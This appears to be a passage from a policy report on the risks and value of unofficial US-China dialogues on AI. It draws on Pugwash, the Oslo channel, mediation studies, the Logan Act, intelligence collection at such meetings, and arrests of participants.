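The agreement among later accounts is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the accounts are connected. Founders Pledge bases its diagram of how Pugwash influenced the Soviet government on Rubinson's *Pugwash literature review* (2019), which cites Evangelista. Martin commented on the Founders Pledge report. Evangelista began the research partly because he knew several of the American scientists and wondered whether their work was having any effect in Moscow.

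Before the 1990s, most histories of Pugwash came from its own members. Rotblat wrote the standard ones in the West, and Pavlichenko, the KGB's man, co-wrote several in the Soviet Union. Both had reasons to make the conferences sound important. But Richard Garwin, an American physicist and long-standing member, thought in 1967 that they had "accomplished almost nothing" beyond educating some people, a few of them very important. He wrote this five years before the missile treaty, but four years after the test ban that supporters regard as Pugwash's great success.

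Founders Pledge is similarly cautious about another famous story. In 1967 Antonín Šnejdárek, who was involved in both Pugwash and the intelligence service of Czechoslovakia, a Soviet ally, told Henry Kissinger that the Soviets feared an American rapprochement with China. Kissinger later helped bring one about, but Founders Pledge thinks he might well have had the idea anyway. If the story is right, though, Šnejdárek gave Kissinger more useful information than any he is known to have obtained himself.

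### Easier to influence, and easier to control

An American scientist with a new idea about missiles had to win over officials, generals, senators and journalists. Evangelista found that in the Soviet Union the general secretary's support could be enough, which made the country surprisingly open to foreign ideas.

One objection is that the same party decided who could talk to foreigners. But scientists such as Topchiev could reach Khrushchev because the party trusted them, and it trusted them because they obeyed. If a convener had insisted on independent Soviet guests, the people who came would have been ones nobody in power listened to.

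In 1958, the physicist Andrei Sakharov, then a leading weapons designer, helped to bring about a Soviet pause in nuclear testing. By 1982 he was a persecuted dissident. *Two Letters to the Pugwash*, a 2026 conference paper, describes how he wrote to Pugwash that year with criticisms from inside the Soviet system. Nobody delivered his letter to the anniversary meeting in Canada, and it reached the West only months later.

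Topchiev's handling of one of Szilard's papers shows how far a loyal delegate would go in passing on an unwelcome argument. In 1959 Szilard argued that the superpowers should accept a balance of terror, which contradicted the Soviet demand for complete disarmament. Topchiev sent the paper to the party's Central Committee, described part of it as a "cynical price list of cities", and advised against publishing it. The argument reached Soviet leaders but not newspaper readers. That was a fairly good result for a donor who wants to change policy, but a failure for one who hopes to start a public debate.

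Centralisation also makes a dialogue fragile. China withdrew from Pugwash after 1960 and stayed away until 1985, although the physicist Zhou Peiyuan kept in touch with foreign colleagues. Czechoslovakia had one of the Soviet bloc's most active Pugwash groups until the Soviet invasion of 1968. Its leading member, the microbiologist Ivan Málek, had taken part in the Prague Spring reforms and had to retire from academic life.

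### What carries over to China

Guest and colleagues compare Chinese participants in AI dialogues with the Soviet members of Pugwash, because both groups are closer to their governments than the Americans are to theirs. The table shows how much of the Soviet experience seems to apply.

| The Soviet Union | China today | How far the lesson applies |
|---|---|---|
| The party approved every delegation | Participants need official permission, and some AI staff face travel controls | Closely |
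| Delegates reported to the leadership | Participants brief officials | Closely, but outsiders can't read the reports |
| A general secretary could overrule the army | The party copied the Soviet structure, and Xi has centralised it further | Only if Xi listens to the people who attend |
| Scientists had few other sources of foreign ideas | Researchers read American papers and often co-write them | Weakly, since a dialogue adds less |
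| The state built the weapons | Companies build many of the leading AI systems | Weakly, since companies have to change their behaviour too |

The first two rows concern control and the last two concern influence. The comparison is unfavourable for donors because the Chinese state can supervise a delegation about as well as the Soviet state did, but a scientist returning from Singapore is less likely to be the first person to tell Beijing about an American idea. The third row matters most and is the hardest to judge. Khrushchev and Gorbachev were unusually willing to listen to scientists with foreign contacts, and a centralised system is just as effective at carrying out the wishes of a less receptive leader.

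AI dialogues carry the same propaganda risk when their conclusions already suit Beijing. The Chinese state press could then use a joint statement as the Soviet press used Pugwash, even if nobody had tampered with the text. A convener can test for this before publishing by checking whether the statement contains something unwelcome to each government.

### What no archive can show

Party and Academy files record what Moscow told its delegates to say and what they claimed to have said. The files contain little about conversations over dinner, where delegates could depart from their instructions. Lüscher therefore finds it hard to judge how well the party controlled them. The meetings were private, and the KGB's files remain largely closed. Researchers know far more about the Stasi's operations because the Stasi's files became public after East Germany collapsed.

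Even complete files might not settle the matter. If a Soviet agent had persuaded an American physicist over several years that missile defence was a mistake, the physicist's letters would show an honest change of mind, just as they would if the physicist had simply heard a good argument. Historians know about operations from receipts, defectors and boasts, and the most successful operations may have left no such evidence.

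The archives also can't show what would have come of meetings that didn't happen. Organisers planned a Pugwash conference in Moscow for April 1960 but postponed it until November. By then the Soviets had shot down an American spy plane and relations had soured. The historian Carola Sachse suggests that an April meeting might have helped the test-ban talks. In 1966 Y. T. Li, a professor at MIT, proposed a study group of American and Chinese scientists. Feld found the idea "extremely interesting" but expected the government to oppose it and the big foundations to refuse to fund it. Historians don't know whether the group ever met.

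## Comparative studies of whether private talks undercut official ones

Many diplomats think that outsiders get in the way of real negotiations, a more practical complaint than that unofficial dialogues serve enemy propaganda. Founders Pledge accepts that a badly run dialogue can "short-circuit" official talks. Washington and Beijing have now agreed to hold official talks on AI, so there is more that unofficial dialogues could disrupt.

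### What one remark can do

Suppose American and Chinese negotiators are discussing how soon each country must tell the other about a serious AI accident. The Americans want one day and the Chinese want a week. At an unofficial dialogue, a retired American official says Washington could accept three days.

If the official is wrong, the Chinese negotiators will hold out for three days and may take the American refusal as bad faith. If the official is right, the negotiators have learned how far the Americans will move without offering anything in return. They can then raise the question at another dialogue, find an American who would accept five days, and quote that answer in the official talks. If the negotiation stalls, leaders on both sides can point to the dialogues as proof that they are dealing with the problem, and put off the hard bargaining.

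Most of the evidence for these harms comes from the Middle East. Wanis-St. John (2006), in *Back-Channel Negotiation*, drew on eight years of research into Israeli-Palestinian talks, including interviews with negotiators from both sides. Wanis-St. John calls using several channels to get the best concession "channel shopping". The Palestinian negotiator Saeb Erekat complained that when the Israelis disliked his answers in the official talks, they negotiated in secret with his colleague Ahmed Qurei. Another Palestinian, Yasser Abed Rabbo, withdrew as chief negotiator in May 2000 with much the same complaint. Both men had reason to resent the colleagues who bypassed them, which may have biased their accounts, but Abed Rabbo felt strongly enough to give up an important job.

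Concessions can also outlast the talks that produced them. If secret talks fail, Wanis-St. John notes, one side may want to start afresh while the other wants to start from the last offer. Pruitt (2008), in *Back-channel Communication in the Settlement of Conflict*, is less worried about this, because participants usually understand that they can withdraw a private proposal. However, the other side will still remember a proposal after it is withdrawn.

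As for talks that replace real bargaining, Wanis-St. John found that secret channels kept Israelis and Palestinians negotiating and renegotiating while little changed on the ground. However, a government can also stall through official talks, without a think tank's help. Yitzhak Shamir, Israel's prime minister when public negotiations opened in 1991, later admitted that he had planned to drag them out while expanding Israeli settlements.

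These cases are only partly comparable to unofficial dialogues on AI. Wanis-St. John studied secret negotiations that leaders had authorised, and distinguishes them from Track 2 dialogues, whose participants can't make commitments on anyone's behalf. An unofficial AI dialogue therefore has less power to damage or rescue official talks than most of these channels had.

### Do officials do better with unofficial help?

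If unofficial efforts usually got in the way of official ones, official efforts should do worse when both are under way. *The effectiveness of tracks of diplomacy strategies in third-party interventions* (Böhmelt, 2010) was the first large statistical test of this. It used conflicts in which outsiders tried to mediate, some of them official (states or international organisations) and others unofficial (private individuals or charities). Böhmelt's later book, *International Mediation Interaction* (2011), has a chapter on the same subject and draws on the International Conflict Management data, a catalogue of conflicts and attempts to settle them.

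On its own, official mediation tended to work best, which Böhmelt attributes to governments' greater leverage and resources. But official and unofficial mediators together could do better than either alone. Founders Pledge reports an improvement by a factor of 1.2 over official mediation alone, so if officials succeeded in 50% of conflicts, adding unofficial support would raise that to 60%.

Mediators don't choose their conflicts at random, so a simple count of successes would be misleading. Böhmelt used a Heckman selection model, which estimates what makes a conflict likely to attract a mediator, and then whether mediation works, adjusting for how mediated conflicts differ from others. This should keep the estimated effect of mediation from being inflated if mediators mostly turned up when the fighting was about to stop anyway.

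That deals with how conflicts come to have a mediator, but not with why some mediated conflicts also attract an unofficial track. Founders Pledge suggests that organisers may pick easy disputes where they can show success, and that parties who badly want a settlement may invite more kinds of help. The invented figures below show how much this could matter. In this example, officials succeed in 70% of easier conflicts and 20% of harder ones, and unofficial mediators make no difference.

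| Who mediates | Easier conflicts | Harder conflicts | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials alone | 60 | 40 | 42 + 8 = 50 |
| Officials and an unofficial track | 80 | 20 | 56 + 4 = 60 |

The unofficial mediators seem to improve the results by a factor of 1.2 even though they contributed nothing. Researchers can adjust for differences they can measure, such as the number of deaths, but they can't easily measure how much two governments want a deal. Founders Pledge rightly calls this kind of study weak evidence.

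Böhmelt's follow-up, *Disaggregating Mediations* (2011), adds that more mediators help only up to a point, and that mediators are less effective when they distrust one another. A donor might take that as a reason not to pay for a sixth US-China dialogue on the same subject. But mediators are outsiders trying to settle someone else's conflict, whereas most people at an AI dialogue belong to one of the two rivals. The findings are also averages, so a few dialogues could do serious damage even if most help slightly.

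### The Oslo channel

The most famous case of private talks overtaking official ones began as something close to an unofficial dialogue. The official talks started in 1991, when Israel opened public negotiations with a Palestinian delegation, first in Madrid and then in Washington. Israel refused to deal with the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO), the Palestinian leadership in exile, so the delegates came from the West Bank and Gaza and privately took their instructions from the PLO. After nearly two years, the two sides had no agreement.

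In January 1993 two Israeli professors, Yair Hirschfeld and Ron Pundak, began meeting PLO officials in Norway. The professors were in close touch with members of their government but held no office. Israeli officials took over after five meetings, and seven meetings later the two sides reached a deal. Israel and the PLO recognised each other and agreed that Israeli troops would begin to withdraw from Gaza and the West Bank town of Jericho. They put off the hardest questions, including Jerusalem, refugees, settlements and borders.

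Secrecy let both leaderships find out whether a deal was possible before admitting that they were talking. It also kept outside events from disrupting the talks. When Israel deported 415 activists from the militant group Hamas in December 1992, the Palestinians walked out of the Washington talks and stayed away until April, but the Norwegian meetings started on time and continued. Jan Egeland, the Norwegian deputy foreign minister who helped to run the channel, said that the delegates in Washington spent nearly all their time blaming each other, while those in Norway spent at least 90% of theirs negotiating. Egeland was comparing his own project with a competing one, although only the Norwegian talks produced an agreement.

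The overlap between the channels also caused confusion. The PLO's leader, Yasser Arafat, told the Washington delegation to take a harder line on Jerusalem so that Israel would put more effort into Oslo. Wanis-St. John reports in *An Assessment of Back Channel Diplomacy* that this at first made Israel's prime minister, Yitzhak Rabin, suspect that the secret Oslo channel might be a trap. Rabin thought of the Washington delegates as moderates, so he assumed the PLO would be even more demanding.

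Israel overcame such doubts partly by checking with Egypt. Foreign Minister Shimon Peres had asked the Egyptians to suggest that the PLO demand Gaza and part of the West Bank. When Qurei made that demand in Norway, Peres could confirm through Cairo that Arafat was behind it. A think tank has no equivalent way to find out whether Beijing supports a Chinese professor's idea.

The drawbacks appeared once the deal became public. Negotiators on both sides of the Washington talks were shocked, and some resigned. The Palestinian negotiators were local leaders whom the PLO needed to win support at home, but several distanced themselves from it or opposed the agreement outright. More than a hundred prominent Palestinians had already signed a newspaper advertisement denouncing the plan to start with Gaza. The Israeli army had no part in the first Oslo talks, and the Palestinian negotiator Hassan Asfour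 thought this was why it took harder positions in the next round. Uri Savir, who led Israel's side, later said that relying on secrecy had caused "a detachment from public opinion".

Hamas and Israeli settlers, who also had no say, fought the agreement with increasing violence, and in November 1995 an Israeli opponent of the peace process killed Rabin. Wanis-St. John thinks secrecy brings an early breakthrough and then diminishing returns. Leaders can carry out an agreement that enrages the people they left out, or break their word to the other side. Either choice creates new opposition, which tempts them to keep the next round of talks secret too.

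It is hard to say how much secrecy contributed to the failure. Wanis-St. John concedes that including the opponents might have made any deal impossible. Settlement building and attacks on civilians would have strained an openly negotiated agreement too.

Pruitt tries to isolate the cause by comparing Oslo with Northern Ireland. The British government and Sinn Féin, the political wing of the Irish Republican Army, also communicated in secret, through a chain of intermediaries that included a Catholic priest. These contacts lasted about nine years, compared with ten months for Oslo. The intermediaries used the time to bring most of the armed groups into public negotiations, which produced the Good Friday Agreement of 1998. Voters then approved the agreement in a referendum. South Africa is another encouraging case. In *Evaluating the Contributions of Track-Two Diplomacy to Conflict Termination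 in South Africa*, Lieberfeld (2002) found that unofficial meetings between white South Africans and the African National Congress contributed directly to the government's decisions about negotiating.

These cases are too few and too different to prove much, but they suggest that secrecy does less harm at the beginning, when people are exploring what might be possible, than at the end, when everyone who could wreck the agreement needs to have had a say in it. For AI, that includes the companies, the armed forces and the US Congress. A dialogue among scientists and former officials who already favour cooperation could agree on an excellent proposal that none of these groups would accept.

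Donors should also be careful about citing Oslo as a success. Founders Pledge notes that observers widely credit it to workshops that the psychologist Herbert Kelman had run for influential Israelis and Palestinians since the 1970s. Wanis-St. John points out that practitioners themselves claimed some of this credit, and that the claims looked premature at best once the fighting resumed.

### Two messages between Washington and Beijing

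In the two best-known US-China cases, unofficial dialogues seem to have helped officials rather than competed with them. The first was the war scare of 2020, when parts of the Chinese army apparently believed the United States was planning an attack in the South China Sea as an "October surprise". General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, reportedly told his Chinese counterpart, "If we're going to attack, I'm going to call you ahead of time."

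The evidence that this fear reached the Pentagon through unofficial dialogues comes from Founders Pledge's anonymous interview with the former policymaker, and American intelligence may have learned of the fear by other means. If the account is right, the participants did what they were best placed to do, which was to pass on the warning and leave the answer to someone who commanded troops. Any promise from a retired general that no attack was coming would have been a guess.

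Passing on accurate information doesn't always calm people down. In 1973 Henry Kissinger, then the US national security adviser, held secret talks with his Egyptian counterpart. President Sadat learned from them that diplomacy would not win the concessions he needed from Israel. According to a former confidant, Sadat decided to go to war only once he was sure the channel had failed.

The second US-China case began when Beijing cut off military talks after Nancy Pelosi, then House Speaker, visited Taiwan in 2022. Sarah Beran told NPR that American officials used unofficial dialogues to suggest what level of officer might meet and what they might discuss, then negotiated those ideas through formal channels. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to restore the talks at their 2023 summit in California. Founders Pledge calls this use of unofficial dialogue a trial balloon. If the Chinese participants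 had objected to an idea, Washington could have dropped it without having formally proposed it.

Beran is a good witness because she was on the official side, which any interference would have harmed. When she was interviewed, though, she was about to become president of an organisation that runs dialogues. The two presidents may also have wanted to restore the talks anyway, in which case the dialogues only saved time.

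Both cases involved a short message that an official wanted to send or needed to hear, and officials did all the bargaining. Nobody had to give up territory or recognise an enemy. People were also happy to talk about both cases. A negotiator who lost a concession because of a stray remark at a dialogue would have less reason to tell a reporter, and might never find out where the other side got the idea.

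Even people who run unofficial dialogues don't think these can replace negotiation. Scott Kennedy, who takes part in one on economics and AI at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told NPR that such dialogues can "buy time" but can't make up for a lack of leadership, and that they need some support from both governments to work.

### The Logan Act

American participants also face a legal risk. In 1798 George Logan, a Philadelphia pacifist, travelled to France on his own initiative to try to end an undeclared naval war with the United States. Congress responded in 1799 with the Logan Act. It bars American citizens who lack official authority from communicating with a foreign government, or its officers or agents, about a dispute with the United States with the intent to influence that government or defeat American policy. The penalty is a fine or up to three years in prison,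 according to the Congressional Research Service's *Conducting Foreign Relations Without Authority* (2015).

Read literally, this could cover a lot of unofficial diplomacy. An American who urges a Chinese official to accept limits on military AI is trying to influence a foreign government on a disputed matter. Some Chinese scholars work for institutes so close to the state that a prosecutor might call those scholars agents of the state.

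The law is almost never used. Prosecutors have brought only two indictments and won no convictions, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Logan Act* (2018) quotes a commentator who called it a "dead letter". The first indictment, in 1803, was of a Kentucky farmer who had written an anonymous newspaper column calling for a western American state allied with France. The case never came to trial because the United States bought Louisiana from France later that year, according to MPR News' *What is the Logan Act, and why does it matter?* (2017). The Federalist Society's *The Logan Act* dates the last indictment to 1852, although former presidents and members of Congress have often dealt with foreign governments without permission since.

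The Logan Act is now used mainly to make accusations. Critics accused Donald Trump of violating it over reported calls with President Putin while Trump was out of office (Washington Examiner, *Critics say Trump's calls with Putin violated the Logan Act*). An accusation is enough to cause trouble for a convener. A university's lawyers may advise a professor not to travel, and a former official who hopes to return to government may decide that the meeting isn't worth a hostile letter from a senator. Founders Pledge therefore advises organisers to make their unofficial status very clear and to tell their governments what they are doing. Telling the government doesn't give them the authority the Act requires, but it makes a charge of secretly defeating American policy much harder to sustain.

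### Keeping governments informed

The same precaution is Founders Pledge's main safeguard against interfering with official talks. The American team at the Thailand dialogue on military AI took this precaution by meeting Pentagon officials beforehand and planning a second meeting for afterwards. Officials who know the agenda can warn a convener that an upcoming session covers something they are about to negotiate. Briefings also keep American negotiators from knowing less than China's about what was said at the dialogue, since Chinese participants report to their government in any case.

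The safeguard works less well when officials don't want to listen. Peter Jones recounts in *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice* that many American diplomats in the 1980s saw unofficial dialogues as irrelevant or a nuisance, and that their attitude had changed little almost twenty years later.

Briefings can also make a dialogue less independent. A participant who has just come from the Pentagon may avoid any idea that officials dislike, as Bernard Feld did at the Pugwash conference in Venice. The Chinese side may also mistake such a person's own opinions for messages from Washington. And participants who know the government's position can reveal it. A convener could reduce this risk by telling officials about the dialogue without asking for their negotiating position in return, but participants who don't know the position might then contradict it by accident.

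Conveners must also decide which part of the government to tell. In 1994 and 1995, while Israel and the PLO were still negotiating interim arrangements, the Israeli minister Yossi Beilin oversaw secret work on a draft of the final settlement. By Beilin's account, he kept Foreign Minister Peres informed but not Prime Minister Rabin. After Rabin's death, neither side thought it could publish the draft. Kissinger did not tell the secretary of state about some of his diplomacy, and he negotiated his own version of a nuclear arms treaty with the Soviet ambassador while the official American delegation was still working on it. A convener who briefed the State Department then would have informed the wrong people. Briefing several departments is safer, but it gives more people the chance to leak the plans or block the meeting.

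Briefing the government is least effective as a safeguard when the government opposes the dialogue altogether. An administration that wants no contact with Beijing can use the briefing to find out which meeting to stop. Founders Pledge hopes that dialogues will keep cooperation going through such periods. In its example, a president who favours talks with a rival loses an election, the outgoing appointees join the dialogue, and official diplomacy resumes four years later with much of the work already done.

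The administration in between would see this as sabotage, and its complaint might have some merit. If experts from the last government tell Chinese officials that a better offer is four years away, those officials have less reason to settle with the current government. Participants can lower that risk by refusing to predict what a future president would accept, though their Chinese counterparts may want that prediction more than anything else on the agenda.

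## Testimony and case reports on spying, false claims and arrests

A participant's guess about what a future president might accept would probably reach Beijing within days. One person told Founders Pledge that some dialogues are "stacked with collectors" from China's Ministry of State Security, its main civilian intelligence agency, and other services. The former US official who talked to DefenseScoop before the Thailand talks also expected collectors, but welcomed them because a message arrives faster "if they write a report and send it directly through their intelligence".

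Both witnesses are anonymous, and neither explained in print how to tell an intelligence collector from a professor taking notes. For some purposes the difference doesn't matter, since Chinese participants brief their government anyway, but it matters a great deal if the collector is there to find recruits.

Americans collect information as well. In July 2026 Jeannette Chu, formerly the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, argued for new official talks on AI, saying they show Washington what China is doing and where it has failed. She asked her audience whether they wanted to lose the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it" (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Chu was defending talks between governments, but a Chinese security officer who read her remark could reasonably suspect Americans at unofficial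 talks of the same aim.

### When a report to Beijing helps

Suppose an American scientist explains at a dialogue that a new computing centre will test models for dangerous flaws. A Chinese professor who hears this may take months to reach an official and may tone the message down, whereas an intelligence officer can file a report the same night. Founders Pledge adds that a government that sends intelligence officers evidently thinks the dialogue is worth its attention. The organisation says it does not want to help anyone spy or obtain non-public information, only to reassure a rival by whatever route works.

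But a donor can't choose what the collector writes down. An officer whose job is to find threats may report the size of the computing centre and leave out the reassurance. Founders Pledge also hopes that participants will notice details such as who defers to whom and how people react to a proposal, which a recruiter would also want to know.

| What a collector learns | A use that helps | A use that harms |
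|---|---|---|
| What a new computing centre is for | Correcting an exaggerated fear | Finding out where the most valuable models are |
| Which American the others defer to | Knowing whose messages to take seriously | Choosing whom to recruit |
| A participant's private doubts about official policy | Seeing that a compromise is possible | Putting pressure on that participant |
| Phone numbers and email addresses | Reaching someone in a crisis | Sending convincing messages that carry spyware |

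Spies can begin recruiting someone at a harmless academic event. In 2015 Dickson Yeo, a Singaporean doctoral student, gave a talk in Beijing on politics in South-East Asia. People working for Chinese intelligence, who said they represented Chinese think tanks, then offered Yeo money for political reports. Yeo later set up a fake consultancy to collect the CVs of Americans with government jobs, and in 2020 pleaded guilty in a US court to acting as an illegal foreign agent. Yeo's case did not involve an unofficial dialogue, but a dialogue would offer a recruiter better targets, because conveners deliberately invite people with friends in government.

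Founders Pledge explains that formal sessions are easy to monitor, so people use them to put their official position on record. In a private conversation, each person can decide what to pass on, but a hidden microphone takes that choice away. This is why participants still worry about eavesdropping, even if everyone reports home. A Chinese scientist who has just admitted that she disagrees with her government has the most to lose. A donor who pays for drinks to get people talking also makes it easier for intelligence collectors to gather information.

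### Hosts with ties to state security

The best-documented link is between the Ministry of State Security and the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a large Beijing think tank that concentrates on the United States. The Open Source Center, a US government unit that studied foreign media, set out the evidence in *Profile of MSS-Affiliated PRC Foreign Policy Think Tank CICIR* (2011). The Chinese press rarely mentions the connection, but in 2009 a journal of the official Xinhua news agency called CICIR "subordinate" to the ministry. The American scholar David Shambaugh wrote in 2002 that the ministry paid most of CICIR's bills. Geng Huichang, who became minister of state security in 2007, reportedly ran CICIR in the early 1990s.

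That is good evidence about whom CICIR serves, but it doesn't show that every researcher there is a spy. The Open Source Center used only published material, some of it from sensationalist Hong Kong magazines, two of which disagreed about CICIR's place in the ministry. Apart from Geng, it found no senior ministry official who had worked at CICIR, or the reverse. The Washington Times (2011) nevertheless said a CIA report had identified CICIR's president, Cui Liru, as a longtime intelligence officer working undercover. Vice President Biden had met Cui at the US embassy in Beijing that August, at what Biden's schedule described as a discussion with academics.

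Conveners could find out whom CICIR worked for, but the China Reform Forum's affiliation was harder to discover. In *'Spies and Lies'*, Kuo (2023) interviewed the Australian analyst Alex Joske, who concluded from Chinese public sources that a bureau of the ministry had run this apparently liberal think tank since it was founded. Undercover officers presented themselves as reformers, arranged meetings with Chinese leaders and told visitors that China would inevitably become democratic. The US embassy quoted them in dozens of cables. According to Joske, the same officers ran secret agents in the United States and tried to blackmail or corrupt some of the foreign scholars they met.

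In *China's Global Influence and Interference Activities*, Joske (2023) told a US congressional commission that united front work and intelligence work are separate but deliberately integrated. The united front is the network of Chinese Communist Party agencies that manages relations with people outside the party, including scientists, business people and Chinese communities abroad. Joske traces this approach to 1939, when the Communist leader Zhou Enlai recommended "nestling intelligence in the united front". Intelligence officers sometimes pose as united front officials, and they staff several organisations that look like ordinary friendship associations.

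In *How China's Spies Fooled an America That Wanted to be Fooled*, a review of Joske's book, the law professor Julian Ku (2023) accepts that the ministry penetrated almost every kind of high-level exchange with American elites, but doubts that this changed US policy. The China Reform Forum popularised the idea that China would rise peacefully, but China's behaviour in the early 2000s gave that idea some support, and a US government busy with terrorism and two wars wanted to believe it. Ku advises continuing to meet Chinese experts and applying an "MSS discount" to most of what they say. A flat discount is crude because it makes a true reassurance as hard to believe as a false one, and true reassurances are a large part of what donors are paying for.

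Since 2008 the Sanya Initiative, now called the U.S.-China Military-to-Military Dialogue, has brought together retired generals and admirals from the two countries. Its Chinese partner is the China Association for International Friendly Contact (CAIFC), which specialists on the Chinese army have long linked to the army's political department. That department handles political warfare, which *The People's Liberation Army General Political Department* (Stokes and Hsiao, 2013) describes as an effort to influence the emotions, reasoning and behaviour of foreign governments and groups. Joske counts the department's Liaison Bureau among China's main agencies for recruiting human sources.

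The dialogue's own records are consistent with that link, and they also show that the US government knew about the meetings. The EastWest Institute's *U.S.-China Sanya Initiative Dialogue 10th Meeting* (2021) reports that delegates met Admiral Miao Hua, the head of the political department, and that the China-United States Exchange Foundation, a Hong Kong body, helped pay for the meeting. The delegates also met the US ambassador, and two embassy officials, including the air attaché, attended as observers. Serving officers from both countries had observed the ninth meeting, according to the institute's *U.S.-China Sanya Initiative Dialogue 9th Meeting* (2021).

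The Stimson Center, an American think tank, took over the dialogue in 2020. CAIFC was still the co-host when four retired American generals went to Beijing in November 2023, although the Stimson Center's *The US-China Military-to-Military Dialogue* (2024) describes the dialogue's leadership, funding base and goals as new. Guest lists and acknowledgements can show who hosted, paid and attended, but not whether CAIFC recruited anybody or changed the advice a retired general later gave.

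The partners in the AI dialogues that Founders Pledge has funded are a centre at Tsinghua University and China's arms control association, not CICIR or CAIFC. But a convener who refused every partner with ties to the party-state would have few to choose from. *Whispering advice, roaring praises*, a study of Chinese think tanks by the German institute MERICS, finds that those which actively support government positions increasingly dominate unofficial dialogues. It still describes the contact as useful if foreigners understand their partners' political mission. A host close to the security services may also write reports that important people read.

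### How a false boast could survive every check

Participants often can't tell how seriously to take a remark. During one round of the military AI talks, a Chinese official said that weapons needed "a 75% safety level". The astonished Americans asked whether a 25% risk of an accident was acceptable. The official asked what harm that would do: "One dead American?" The former US official who told DefenseScoop about the exchange thought it might have been a joke. Someone who took it literally would have reported to Washington that China accepts an accident in one of every four uses.

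Reassurances also need checking, because a false one could make a government careless. At nuclear talks run by the Pacific Forum, Chinese delegates said that China would not make nuclear threats over Taiwan, and Founders Pledge warns against taking this at face value. The engineer Missy Cummings, whom Founders Pledge quotes, has warned that exaggerated claims about AI could push other countries into copying "potentially unachievable capabilities, at great effort and expense".

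Here is an invented example of how that could happen. A Chinese naval officer who hopes to deter the United States tells a Chinese delegate that the navy has underwater drones ready to find and follow American submarines with no human help. The software has worked only in a harbour, with three drones and a Chinese submarine, but the delegate believes the officer and repeats the claim over dinner.

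American analysts had thought there was a 10% chance that such a system worked. They estimate that a delegate would make this claim 60% of the time if the system worked and 20% of the time if it didn't. They should raise their estimate to 25%, since 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.18) = 0.25. Before they do, the claim has to pass the first check that Founders Pledge recommends.

The convener makes that check by asking for evidence that the claim is true, and the delegate produces a video of the harbour test. The video is genuine, but it doesn't show whether the drones could follow a quieter submarine in deep water. A refusal to provide evidence would have been no easier to interpret, because a navy would also keep a working system secret.

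In the debrief that evening, the Americans correctly agree that the delegate seemed sincere. A sonar engineer might have explained why the harbour was an easy test, but the convener had invited only experts on language models and arms control. The convener follows Founders Pledge's advice and notes in the report that nobody has corroborated the claim. An official then cuts the report to one page for a busy superior and leaves out the note.

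In this example, comparing what people hear at different dialogues makes the analysts' estimate worse. A month later, a delegate at another meeting repeats the story after hearing it from the same naval officer. The analysts mistake this for independent confirmation, repeat their calculation and arrive at 50%. They should have stayed at about 25%, because the second delegate added almost no new information. The Chatham House rule makes this mistake more likely, since it makes a claim harder to trace to its source. Founders Pledge hopes that comparisons will expose coordinated deception, but reports that coordination between dialogues is "ad-hoc and highly limited".

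Intelligence agencies also have satellite photographs of sailors loading drones onto ships and trade records of the navy buying suitable chips, but the harbour project would explain both. An agency might also intercept a call in which a Chinese official praises the system, without knowing that the official had heard about it from the same officer.

Suppose protection for the submarines would cost $4 billion and prevent a $10 billion loss if the drones worked. It is worth buying only if the chance that they work is above 40%, so the Pentagon would wait if it put that chance at 25% and go ahead if it put it at 50%. Beijing's analysts would then see the spending, conclude that the Americans fear underwater drones, and recommend paying for a much larger programme.

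The same checks would catch many cruder lies. If a delegate invented a giant computing centre, analysts could look for its power supply and chips. A false boast about software is more likely to go undetected, particularly when the person repeating it is honest. The most useful extra check would be to ask delegates how they know what they claim and record their answers. But a spy would ask the same question, and a delegate who names the naval officer could get into serious trouble at home.

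### Arrests, visas and exit bans

In December 2018 Chinese officers detained Michael Kovrig in Beijing. Kovrig, a Canadian diplomat on leave, worked for the International Crisis Group, which studies how to prevent wars. He often talked to Chinese officials and scholars. Nine days earlier, Canada had arrested Meng Wanzhou, the chief financial officer of the Chinese company Huawei, at the request of the United States. China accused Kovrig of spying, which Canada denied. China held him for more than 1,000 days and released him within hours of Meng's release in September 2021.

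Beijing denied any connection between the cases, but the timing makes that hard to believe. If Beijing held Kovrig as leverage, greater discretion at meetings would not have protected him.

More recently, Chinese authorities detained Min Zin, an American political analyst, in Yunnan province on 3 June 2026. The US government says they are holding him improperly, while China says it suspects him of breaking Chinese law, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Neither case arose from an AI dialogue, but both men did the kind of work that gets people invited to one.

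The *New York Times* reported in April 2019 that as many as thirty Chinese scholars, many of them specialists in American affairs, had lost their US visas or had them put under review in the past year. FBI agents had questioned some of them. Zhu Feng, a prominent expert on America at Nanjing University, lost a visa at Los Angeles airport on the way home. Losing a visa is much less serious than three years in prison, but it can end a scholar's part in a dialogue, and it puts pressure on the people in China who know the United States best.

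Most of the danger to Chinese participants comes from their own government. Rules that took effect on 15 September 2026 allow it to stop citizens from leaving if they break export-control or technology-transfer rules in ways that may endanger China's industrial or technological security, as 黃 reported. It can also bar people who do something illegal abroad from leaving again for six months to three years after they return. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told AFP that officials can define such offences vaguely and adjust them easily. An engineer who accidentally reveals a training method at a dialogue might fall under either provision. Chong expects that outsiders won't learn how Beijing will use the rules until it applies them.

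Some AI staff already needed approval to travel before these rules took effect, and later that month Bloomberg reported that officials had recently begun to require it for some executives' families too. *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* (吳, 2026) reports that Bloomberg's sources expect the requirement to cover more people, and mentions speculation that families were included to stop them from fleeing together. Whatever the reason, an engineer at a meeting abroad now has more reason to worry about what a careless remark could mean for a husband, wife or child.

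These cases can't give us a rate of harm, because conveners don't publish total attendance at the dialogues, successful recruiters stay quiet, and threatened scholars may not tell anyone. A record without arrests is also weak evidence that travel is safe. If a convener had sent 200 people on one trip each without an arrest, the true risk could still be as high as about 1.5% per trip, by the statistical rule of three. That estimate assumes the risk stays constant, but Kovrig's probably rose overnight because of an arrest in Vancouver.

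### Who has agreed to the risk?

A participant can lose years of freedom, while a donor may lose some money and a convener may lose some reputation. A retired American general is fairly well placed to judge the danger. The general has probably had security training, can ask old colleagues for advice and can decline without explaining why. A Chinese engineer may need an employer's permission to go, or may find it awkward to refuse if the employer wants someone there. The engineer also can't know which remarks officials will consider illegal next year.

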